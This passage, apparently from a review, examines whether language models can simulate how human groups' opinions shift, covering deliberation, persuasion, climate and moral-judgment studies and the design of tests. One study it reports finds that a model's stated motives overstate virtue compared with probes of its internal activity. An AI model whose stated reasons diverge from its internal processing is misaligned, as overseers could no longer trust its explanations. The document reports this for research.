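| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 52.8 |

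Only Claude-Haiku-5.5 started within the margin of error of the real panel. The models' estimates for each group were off by 10 to 32 points on average, but where two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points, the models ranked them correctly in at least 17 of 21 comparisons.

After the study materials, the panel's support for resuming rose by 2.3 points, but support fell in five of the six simulations, by up to 28 points. In the Qwen-3.8-flash simulation, support fell from 89 percent but ended this stage only 2 points from the panel's, so a researcher who looked only at the second survey would have counted the simulation as a success.

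The real discussion left the panel's figure almost unchanged, while the simulated discussions moved it by 2 to 18 points. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real outcome. Knowledge leakage doesn't seem to explain this, because all six models had learned that the panel recommended resuming. Giving the reactors invented names brought no model's result more than 2 points closer to the panel's.

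The panel's figure stayed steady even though the undecided share fell from 35.8 percent at the start to 3.3 percent at the end. As a share of everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting rose from about 28 to 39 percent. When Jang and colleagues also offered the simulated citizens an undecided option, between 11 and 67 percent chose it at the start and between 0 and 27 percent at the end. Predicting no change in the table's percentage would have been almost right, but it would have missed that a third of the panel made up its mind.

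As in the American test, the simulated and real groups received different treatments. The simulation used summaries of only about 340 Korean characters each, and three rounds of short comments replaced the real group's three-day session with experts and moderators. These differences could explain some of the wrong shifts, but not the wrong starting opinions, which came before the treatment.

#### What the discussion contributed

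Jang and colleagues repeated the exercise with each simulated citizen seeing only its own earlier statements. In every model, the final results were within 9 points of those from the discussions. Much of the movement that looks like persuasion can therefore occur even when simulated citizens don't see each other's statements.

They had found similar results with eight other policy questions, on the environment and the low birth rate. Groups of six began evenly split, and 40 to 50 percent of participants changed sides over three rounds. When the first prompt included one line restating the participant's position, only 0 to 27 percent changed sides, depending on the model and on whether the position was the model's own survey answer or an assigned one. For GPT-6-sol, at most 1 percent did.

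The effect seems to depend on the participant's own words. When the researchers removed these from the transcript before the final survey, many participants changed sides again. In a separate experiment on the reactors, the same argument against a simulated citizen's position changed 81 to 93 percent of answers when it was labeled as that citizen's own last statement, but only 10 to 57 percent when it was labeled as another participant's.

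In the last column of the table, stating the respondent's real first answer brought every simulation closer to the panel's final result, but mainly because the simulated citizens took the side they were told they supported. Among those whose stated side conflicted with their answer after the materials, 88 to 100 percent ended up on the stated side. The best simulation in that column still missed the panel's final figure by 5.4 points, whereas repeating the panel's first result would have missed it by 2.2.

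### Reddit comments, with real starting opinions

The test by Pohl and colleagues matches the treatment much more closely. Their 391 British participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic they then read three comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, and rated the statement again. The models received the same comments, along with each person's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

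When the simulations started from the real first ratings, the simulated second ratings differed from the real ones by only 0.01 to 0.12 points on average. But the typical error for an individual was 0.64 to 0.90 points, which is large on a five-point scale. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest individual error. Some errors for different topics or sets of comments were also in opposite directions, so they cancelled out in the overall average.

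The models changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by smaller amounts. An invented group of four shows how the average can hide this difference.

| Person | Real change | Simulated change | Error of the simulation | Error of a forecast of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

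The simulation predicts the group's average shift perfectly, but a forecast that nobody changes their opinion is more accurate for individuals. Pohl and colleagues don't include such a forecast in their main results. It would be a hard baseline to beat, because so many of their participants did not change their opinions.

The models also responded to differences in wording that mattered little to people. Half the participants saw each statement reversed, for example that there should be no universal basic income. Real people's support for the policy fell by similar amounts under the two wordings, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Among Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants, it fell by 0.54 points under the positive wording and 0.05 under the negative one. None of the six models predicted which comments people would find convincing, and the average correlation between simulated and real rankings was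 close to zero for each.

Demographic and personality details contributed little to accuracy. The researchers tested three models with either or both removed from the personas, keeping the first rating and topic familiarity, and accuracy did not consistently improve or worsen. All six models failed when they had to invent the first rating, and they chose too few extreme opinions.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems when twelve models simulated 341 participants using only their demographic and personality details. The participants rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, saw other people's ratings and could then revise their own. The models' first ratings correlated with the real participants' at 0.31 at best, and the models generally changed their ratings more than people did. In 11 of the 12 models, the changes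 followed other people's ratings more closely than real participants' changes did, and the difference was significant in eight.

### What a simulation needs before its shifts are informative

The three tests differ in what the simulation had to work with.

| | America in One Room | Shin-Kori | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants received | Briefing, discussion and experts over a weekend | Study materials, then a three-day session | Three comments |
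| Simulated participants received | Briefing | Two short summaries and simulated discussion | The same three comments |
| Real starting opinions | No | In one condition | Yes |
| Irrelevant-text control | Two models | No | No |

Real starting opinions matter most in a simulation. The Reddit test is the best evidence for this, because the same models did much better with them than without them. They may matter in the American test too. On the statement that the other side doesn't know enough, GPT-5.1 rose from 4.75 to 6.03, while real participants went from 5.97 to 5.96. This counts as a reversal because the real participants moved slightly down, but GPT-5.1's final answer was only 0.07 from theirs. Wali and Tayyab argue that measuring the change removes errors in the starting point. That is true only if the size of a change doesn't depend on where a person starts. In the simple model it does,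 because people with different prior beliefs have different distances to move.

Supplying those opinions is not enough, and it can make a simulation look better than it is. People's later opinions resemble their earlier ones, so a model that copies the first answer will usually come close to the second. The Shin-Kori result with restated positions mostly reflects this resemblance. How the prompt presents the opinion also seems to matter. The Reddit simulations still changed too often when the opinion was one more fact about a person whose next rating the model had to predict, but they rarely changed when it was an instruction about which side to support. A test should therefore score the predicted change between the two answers, rather than the second answer, and compare that score with the score for a forecast of no change.

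The simulated and real groups also need the same treatment. If the real group talked for three days and the model only read two paragraphs, the model may fail to match the group because of that difference. A second run should replace the information with an irrelevant text, to show how much the model's answers shift without relevant information. Real people need a comparison group for the same purpose.

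The climate-norm simulations by Shao and colleagues met nearly all these conditions, so the shortfall in Claude Sonnet 5.5's simulated belief changes is some evidence of how the model responds to the information. It is much harder to infer how a model responds to information from GPT-5.1's extra hostility or the simulated Korean majority against the reactors.

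## Does matching a group's opinions show that its reasons have been modelled?

A simulator that correctly reproduces a group's current opinions may be copying how often people give each answer, or it may be modelling why they give it. The distinction would matter less if realistic answers usually came with accurate treatment effects, because researchers could then check the answers and trust the effects. Li and Ji tested whether they do by scoring the same simulated people on both the realism of their answers and the accuracy of their treatment effects.

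### Accurate answers, inaccurate effects

Li and Ji's main data come from an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each participant received one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or none. Some of these gave information, such as how many climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, while others asked people to imagine something, for example by writing a letter to future generations. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100. They could also do an online task to have up to eight trees planted, and Li and Ji converted the number of trees to the same scale.

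Li and Ji had three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulate the participants using their real age, country, education, possessions, politics and estimate of the scientific consensus. They compared the models with two simple regressions that used the same kind of background facts.

| Average error (points out of 100) | Individual answers | Treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
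| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

On average, the language models' error was 1.07 times that of the regressions on answers, but 2.10 times on treatment effects.

This can happen because no short profile predicts one person's answer well, and individual errors largely cancel out in a group average. Suppose a simulator misses every answer by 24 points, half too high and half too low. If it then adds 8 points to everyone in the treated group, half of that group's errors grow to 32 points and half shrink to 16. The average size of the errors is still 24 points, but the estimated treatment effect is wrong by 8.

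The regressions had an advantage because Li and Ji fitted a separate one for each intervention, using responses from 80 percent of the people who had received it. A researcher forecasting a new intervention would have no such data. The human effects are also noisy, since each country had only about 80 people per condition on average. The comparison still shows that methods with similar errors on answers can have very different errors on effects, but it doesn't show that language models are worse than other ways of forecasting a new intervention.

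The test of prompts is closer to what researchers do in practice, since without experimental results they would probably choose the prompt whose answers best match real ones. When Li and Ji did this with 5,093 people from the control group, the best match came from a prompt that included the real answers of six similar people. But this prompt increased the error on treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. This is surprising because the six examples for a treated person came from people who had received the same treatment.

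Another prompt had the model work out the person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. This reduced the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations and lowered the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. Choosing prompts by how well their answers matched would not have consistently selected this one.

The prompt about values produced the most accurate effects but the least realistic connection between what people believed and what they did. Among real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with planting trees. In GPT-4o-mini's simulation, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. The more accurate effects may therefore not have come from modelling people's reasons.

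Li and Ji repeated the analysis on two other climate experiments, one in 12 countries and one in 27, with 20,785 people in total. Again, more realistic answers did not consistently go with more accurate effects. The two errors also had different sources. In the 62-country data, the type of outcome accounted for more than 92 percent of the variation in answer errors but at most 41 percent of the variation in effect errors. All three experiments concern climate change, and the models were small, so the discrepancy may be larger or smaller for newer models and other subjects.

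### Weakening and reversing the message

Li and Ji tested whether the simulated effects depended on what the messages said by editing three of the interventions and giving them to GPT-4o-mini. One edit only paraphrased the text, another removed its evidence and appeals, and a third made it argue against climate action. A model that responds to content should predict roughly the same effect for the paraphrase, a smaller one for the weakened text and a much lower or opposite one for the reversed text.

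The results for beliefs and policy views partly fit this pattern. GPT-4o-mini had overestimated the effects of the original messages. Reversing the message about scientific consensus reduced its overestimate by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support, and reversing a message about changing social norms reduced it by 2.4 and 2.2 points. If the model had fully followed the argument, reversing a message should always have had a larger effect than the milder edits, but it sometimes did not.

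The estimates for tree planting showed no consistent pattern. Removing the persuasive content of the consensus message raised the error by 3.5 points, while reversing it lowered the error by 1.3 points. Li and Ji suggest that the model predicts behaviour partly from attitudes. Telling it that behaviour changes less than attitudes do, and more slowly, reduced the error for the consensus message but increased it by 8 points for an exercise about one's future self.

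No real participants read the edited messages, so these tests can show whether the simulation responds coherently but not whether it responds as people would.

### Changing a few words and most of the meaning

Moral scenarios are a sharper test because changing a word or two can reverse the verdict. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short scenarios from a set on which GPT-3.5 had matched human ratings almost perfectly, and changed the facts while keeping most of the words. A sample of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

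| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

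The ratings of all four models correlated with people's at 0.97 or more for the original scenarios, but only at between 0.46 and 0.64 for the reworded ones. Rewording changed people's average rating of a scenario by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments, so that extra training seems to have made little difference here.

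The models matched people's ratings almost perfectly at baseline but failed to respond to changes that mattered to people, as one would expect if they relied on familiar wording. Some of the new scenarios were bizarre, though. In one, a person closes a lift door before an "elderly mosquito" can get in, and in another, a man blocks his wife from leaving earth. People's ratings of such items may have moved towards the middle partly because the scenarios confused them. But confusion can't easily explain the prisoner result, where people went from clear approval to disapproval.

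Schröder and colleagues tested older models, and nobody appears to have repeated their test on current ones. More recent work on other dilemmas suggests that newer models respond to context, but not always as people do. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to achieve something good. They stated the benefits explicitly, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a relative. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

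The researchers also asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted by 8 points when the benefits were explicit, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 12 when the person affected was close to them. Explicit benefits, which moved people least, had the largest effect on most models.

A model could agree with people more often on the original dilemmas and still match their shifts less closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on half of the original dilemmas, and the much smaller OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35 percent. But OpenHermes's shifts correlated more closely with people's than Claude's did for all three types of change.

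These correlations are uncertain. If the 132 people were evenly divided, about 33 answered each version of a dilemma, and chance alone could typically move the difference between two versions by up to 12 points. That is as large as the average shift, so even a perfect simulator could have a low correlation. The versions also differed mostly in emphasis rather than in facts. Stating a benefit that was already implied may change people's answers without telling them anything new.

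### The same verdict with different motives

People often judge an act by why they think someone did it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. The doctor either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) rated the doctor's character and motives on scales from 1 to 6.

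The models' average character ratings correlated strongly with the smaller human group's across the four versions (0.90 to 0.95). Four averages are very few for a correlation, so the changes in the ratings are more informative. The table shows how the ratings differed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
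| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought more highly of a doctor who reported the fraud, but they also suspected more hostility towards the colleague and saw no greater wish to help others. All five models' ratings showed a greater wish to help. People who suspected hostility also judged the doctor's character more harshly, and this correlation was weaker in four of the five models' ratings. A correlation doesn't prove that the suspected motive influenced the judgement of the doctor's character.

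If a simulated group reached the same verdict as the real group for different reasons, it could respond differently to a new fact. Suppose some people in the real group suspected the doctor of holding a grudge against the colleague, and nobody in the simulated group did. If both groups then learned that the doctor and the colleague are close friends, those who had suspected a grudge might think better of the doctor, while the simulated group would have no such suspicion to revise. The simulation could therefore match the real group's original verdict and still get the shift wrong.

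In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found similar tendencies in four newer Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. When a doctor reported the fraud, all four models rated the doctor as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

The researchers also changed a premise in a parallel story, in which an insurance employee learns that colleagues have misled customers. When people explained in their own words why he acted as he did, between 8.5 and 16.3 percent mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, depending on the version. Such a wish appeared in at most 1 percent of answers from Google's Gemma 4 12B. The model's figure rose to between 55 and 93 percent when the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, compared with between 0 and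 7 percent when they added one about moving an armchair.

Gemma could therefore use a reason for malice when the text gave one but, unlike some people, rarely inferred one on its own. Its answers changed much more with the relevant fact than with the irrelevant one. However, no people read the version with the grudge, so we can't tell whether the change was the right size.

#### Asking a model for its reasons

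A more direct approach is to ask a simulator why it gave an answer. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 short moral cases, although its models answered for themselves rather than as members of a group. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89 percent of verdicts. For everyday wrongs, models and people also chose from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and promise-keeping.

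The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two respondents both chose by the number that either of them chose. The average overlap was 0.35 between a model and a person, and only 0.42 between two people, so the models agreed with people only a little less than people agreed with each other. The three leading models overlapped more with one another, at 0.69, so a group simulated with them may give reasons that are too uniform. However, the study used only five human annotators, and other people might have chosen differently.

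Machidon and colleagues don't treat these answers as evidence of how the models reached their verdicts. Wu and Shi's results support that caution. They used linear probes, simple statistical tools trained here to detect motives in a model's internal activity. On their scale, 1 is the level found in texts that state the motive outright, and 0 is the level in texts that state an opposing one. When the doctor reported the fraud to an outside authority, Gemma rated duty as a motive at 1.26, while the probe measured it at 0.66. For hostility, the rating and the probe did not differ significantly. Gemma seems to overstate good motives in its answers, but not to hide a suspicion of bad ones.

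The combinations of answers that individual people give are another sign of their reasons. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared complete sets of 100 survey answers. They also built artificial respondents by drawing each answer separately from the real distribution for that question. As a group, these respondents match the real distribution on every question, but their answers to different questions are unrelated. For example, an artificial respondent who thinks there are very many immigrants is no more likely than the others to want fewer.

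Under the main settings, all six language models represented the range of real respondents even less well than this method did. Some larger models, and some given more of each person's earlier answers, came close to it or did better. None did as well as a statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions. The comparison favours both statistical methods, because they used the real answers of the people they had to match. Still, a good match on each question separately doesn't show that the simulated people hold realistic combinations of beliefs and opinions.

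### A battery of tests

Changing several facts can reveal more than changing one. In a variation on the earlier invented example, group A still believes that the immigrant share is 30 percent and gives it a weight of 0.05 points per percentage point. Group B's opinion now depends, with the same weight, on unemployment among immigrants, which its members believe to be 26 percent. Researchers ask both groups to suppose different figures, and everyone accepts them for the sake of argument.

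The table compares the shifts of groups A and B with those of two simulators. The frequency-copying simulator always repeats the group's current answers. The typical-shift simulator has learned that good news about immigrants makes people friendlier and bad news makes them less friendly, so it moves every opinion 0.5 points in the expected direction. A simulator that models the reasons correctly would match both groups' columns.

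| Fact to suppose | Group A | Group B | Average of A and B | Frequency-copying | Typical-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country has 40 national parks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrant share is 20% | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Immigrant share is 10% | −1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Immigrant share is 40% | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Immigrant unemployment is 6% | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

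A researcher who tested only a 10 percent share and a 6 percent unemployment rate, and looked only at the average, would give the typical-shift simulator a perfect score.

**An irrelevant fact.** Both simulators pass this test, so it can't show that reasons have been modelled. It can rule out a simulator whose answers shift after it reads any text, as GPT-5.1's did after it read articles about pasta. Researchers need to check that the added text is irrelevant. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two reviewers inspected 100 dilemmas with edits meant to preserve the moral conflict. They judged the conflict intact in every case, but only 94 percent passed all the checks for unintended changes and natural wording.

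Another test is to reverse the fact. Group A becomes less friendly to immigrants when it supposes a higher share. The frequency-copying simulator fails this test because its prediction doesn't change, but the typical-shift simulator passes. Real opinions don't always reverse when the fact does. In the Latin American experiment, good and bad news about crime both made people more punitive.

One test is to vary the size of the stated fact. Group A shifts twice as far when the share is 10 percent as when it is 20 percent. The typical-shift simulator predicts the same shift for both, so it fails. The relationship between the share and the shift need not be linear, as the German results on welfare concerns showed.

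Changing a fact that matters to only one group is the most revealing test if researchers use two facts, one for each group. If they change only the immigrant share, group A's opinions might shift more than group B's only because group A's members are more easily persuaded. That explanation fails if group B's opinions shift more than group A's when the fact is about unemployment. The same design would suit the death penalty, with one fact about deterrence and one about what offenders deserve.

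For a real correction, researchers should also measure what people believe after receiving it. As before, learning the true share of 14 percent moves group A's estimate halfway there and its opinion by −0.4 points. A simulator in which everyone adopts the true figure, but with a weight of only 0.025, also predicts −0.4. It gets the opinion shift right but the change in belief and the weight wrong. If the group heard the same figure from a source it fully trusted, its opinion would shift by −0.8, but the simulator would still predict −0.4.

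Asking people about a belief can influence their opinion, because the question may prompt them to connect the two. Similarly, a language model that has just written down an estimate may make its next answer fit. Researchers can check for this by asking only a random half of the real group for an estimate, and by running the simulation with and without the question. Even then, the opinion may shift through a belief that nobody measured, because learning one fact can change what people believe about others (cross-learning).

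### Could a simulator pass without modelling reasons?

A language model could pass all of these tests just by having learned more about how groups' opinions typically shift. Its training data include many reports and discussions of survey experiments. It may have learned, for example, that Republicans respond more than Democrats to favourable facts about immigrants. With enough rules like this, it could predict which groups will change their opinions without modelling what their members care about. It could also reproduce a published result from its training data.

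Memorized results are the easier problem to detect. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "leakage" for any feature of a test that lets a model use information it should not have, and "contamination" for cases where the test itself was in the training data. Contamination differs from knowledge leakage into a persona, because a model can give its personas the right misperceptions and still have been trained on the experiment's results.

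The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) warn in *Large Language Models* that any predictive success may reflect leakage from the training data. One way to rule this out is to use a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are already public, and test it only on material published afterwards. A downloaded copy of the weights stays the same, whereas a company may change a model on its own servers without notice and may train it further on the test questions that researchers send.

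If researchers download the model before they collect or publish the human results of an information-provision experiment, the model can't have memorized those results. It could still have memorized results from similar experiments, and a new correction of people's beliefs about the immigrant share will probably have much the same effect as earlier ones.

Another check is to change the right answer and see whether the system's estimates change with it. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a test of an AI data-analysis system on a famous job-training dataset, for which the published effect on earnings is $1,794. The researchers disguised the data and shifted the true effect by various amounts. The system's estimates rose by about 80 cents for every dollar added to the true effect, whereas a system reciting the published figure would have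 kept giving estimates near $1,794.

Survey researchers can't easily change the true effect, because it depends on how people respond. But they can keep the format of a well-known experiment, replace its facts with new ones, and run the new version on both real and simulated respondents. If the new facts change people's policy views but the simulation still predicts the small shift found in the original, it may be relying on the earlier result.

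New and counterfactual premises also help test whether a simulator has only learned how opinions usually shift, especially when a group's own reasons imply the opposite shift. Most people would probably think less well of immigrants if they supposed that few of them work. But a group that opposes immigration mainly because it fears competition for jobs should find this reassuring. A simulator that has learned only the typical response will get the direction wrong for that group. Researchers could make the test harder by inventing a policy and the facts about it, so that no published result describes how people respond.

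Such tests limit the alternative explanation but can't rule it out. A model might have a rule about people who fear for their jobs, and a more detailed rule for the next exception. If its rules predicted which fact moves which people, in which direction and how far, even for untested premises, they would be hard to tell apart from a model of the group's reasons. But every test battery covers a limited number of facts, and two simulators whose predictions match on all of them may differ on the next one.

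Evidence from inside a model could reduce this doubt. Wu and Shi read Gemma's internal activity and also altered it. When they pushed it in the direction associated with a bad motive, the model's ratings of hostility and self-interest rose to human levels, which suggests that the representation affects the answer. The same approach might show whether a simulated opinion depends on the believed share of immigrants, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give for their leading models.

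The real group's reasons are uncertain too, because people may state reasons that their opinions don't depend on. Researchers therefore have to infer a group's reasons largely from how its opinions shift, and those shifts are often too small to measure precisely.
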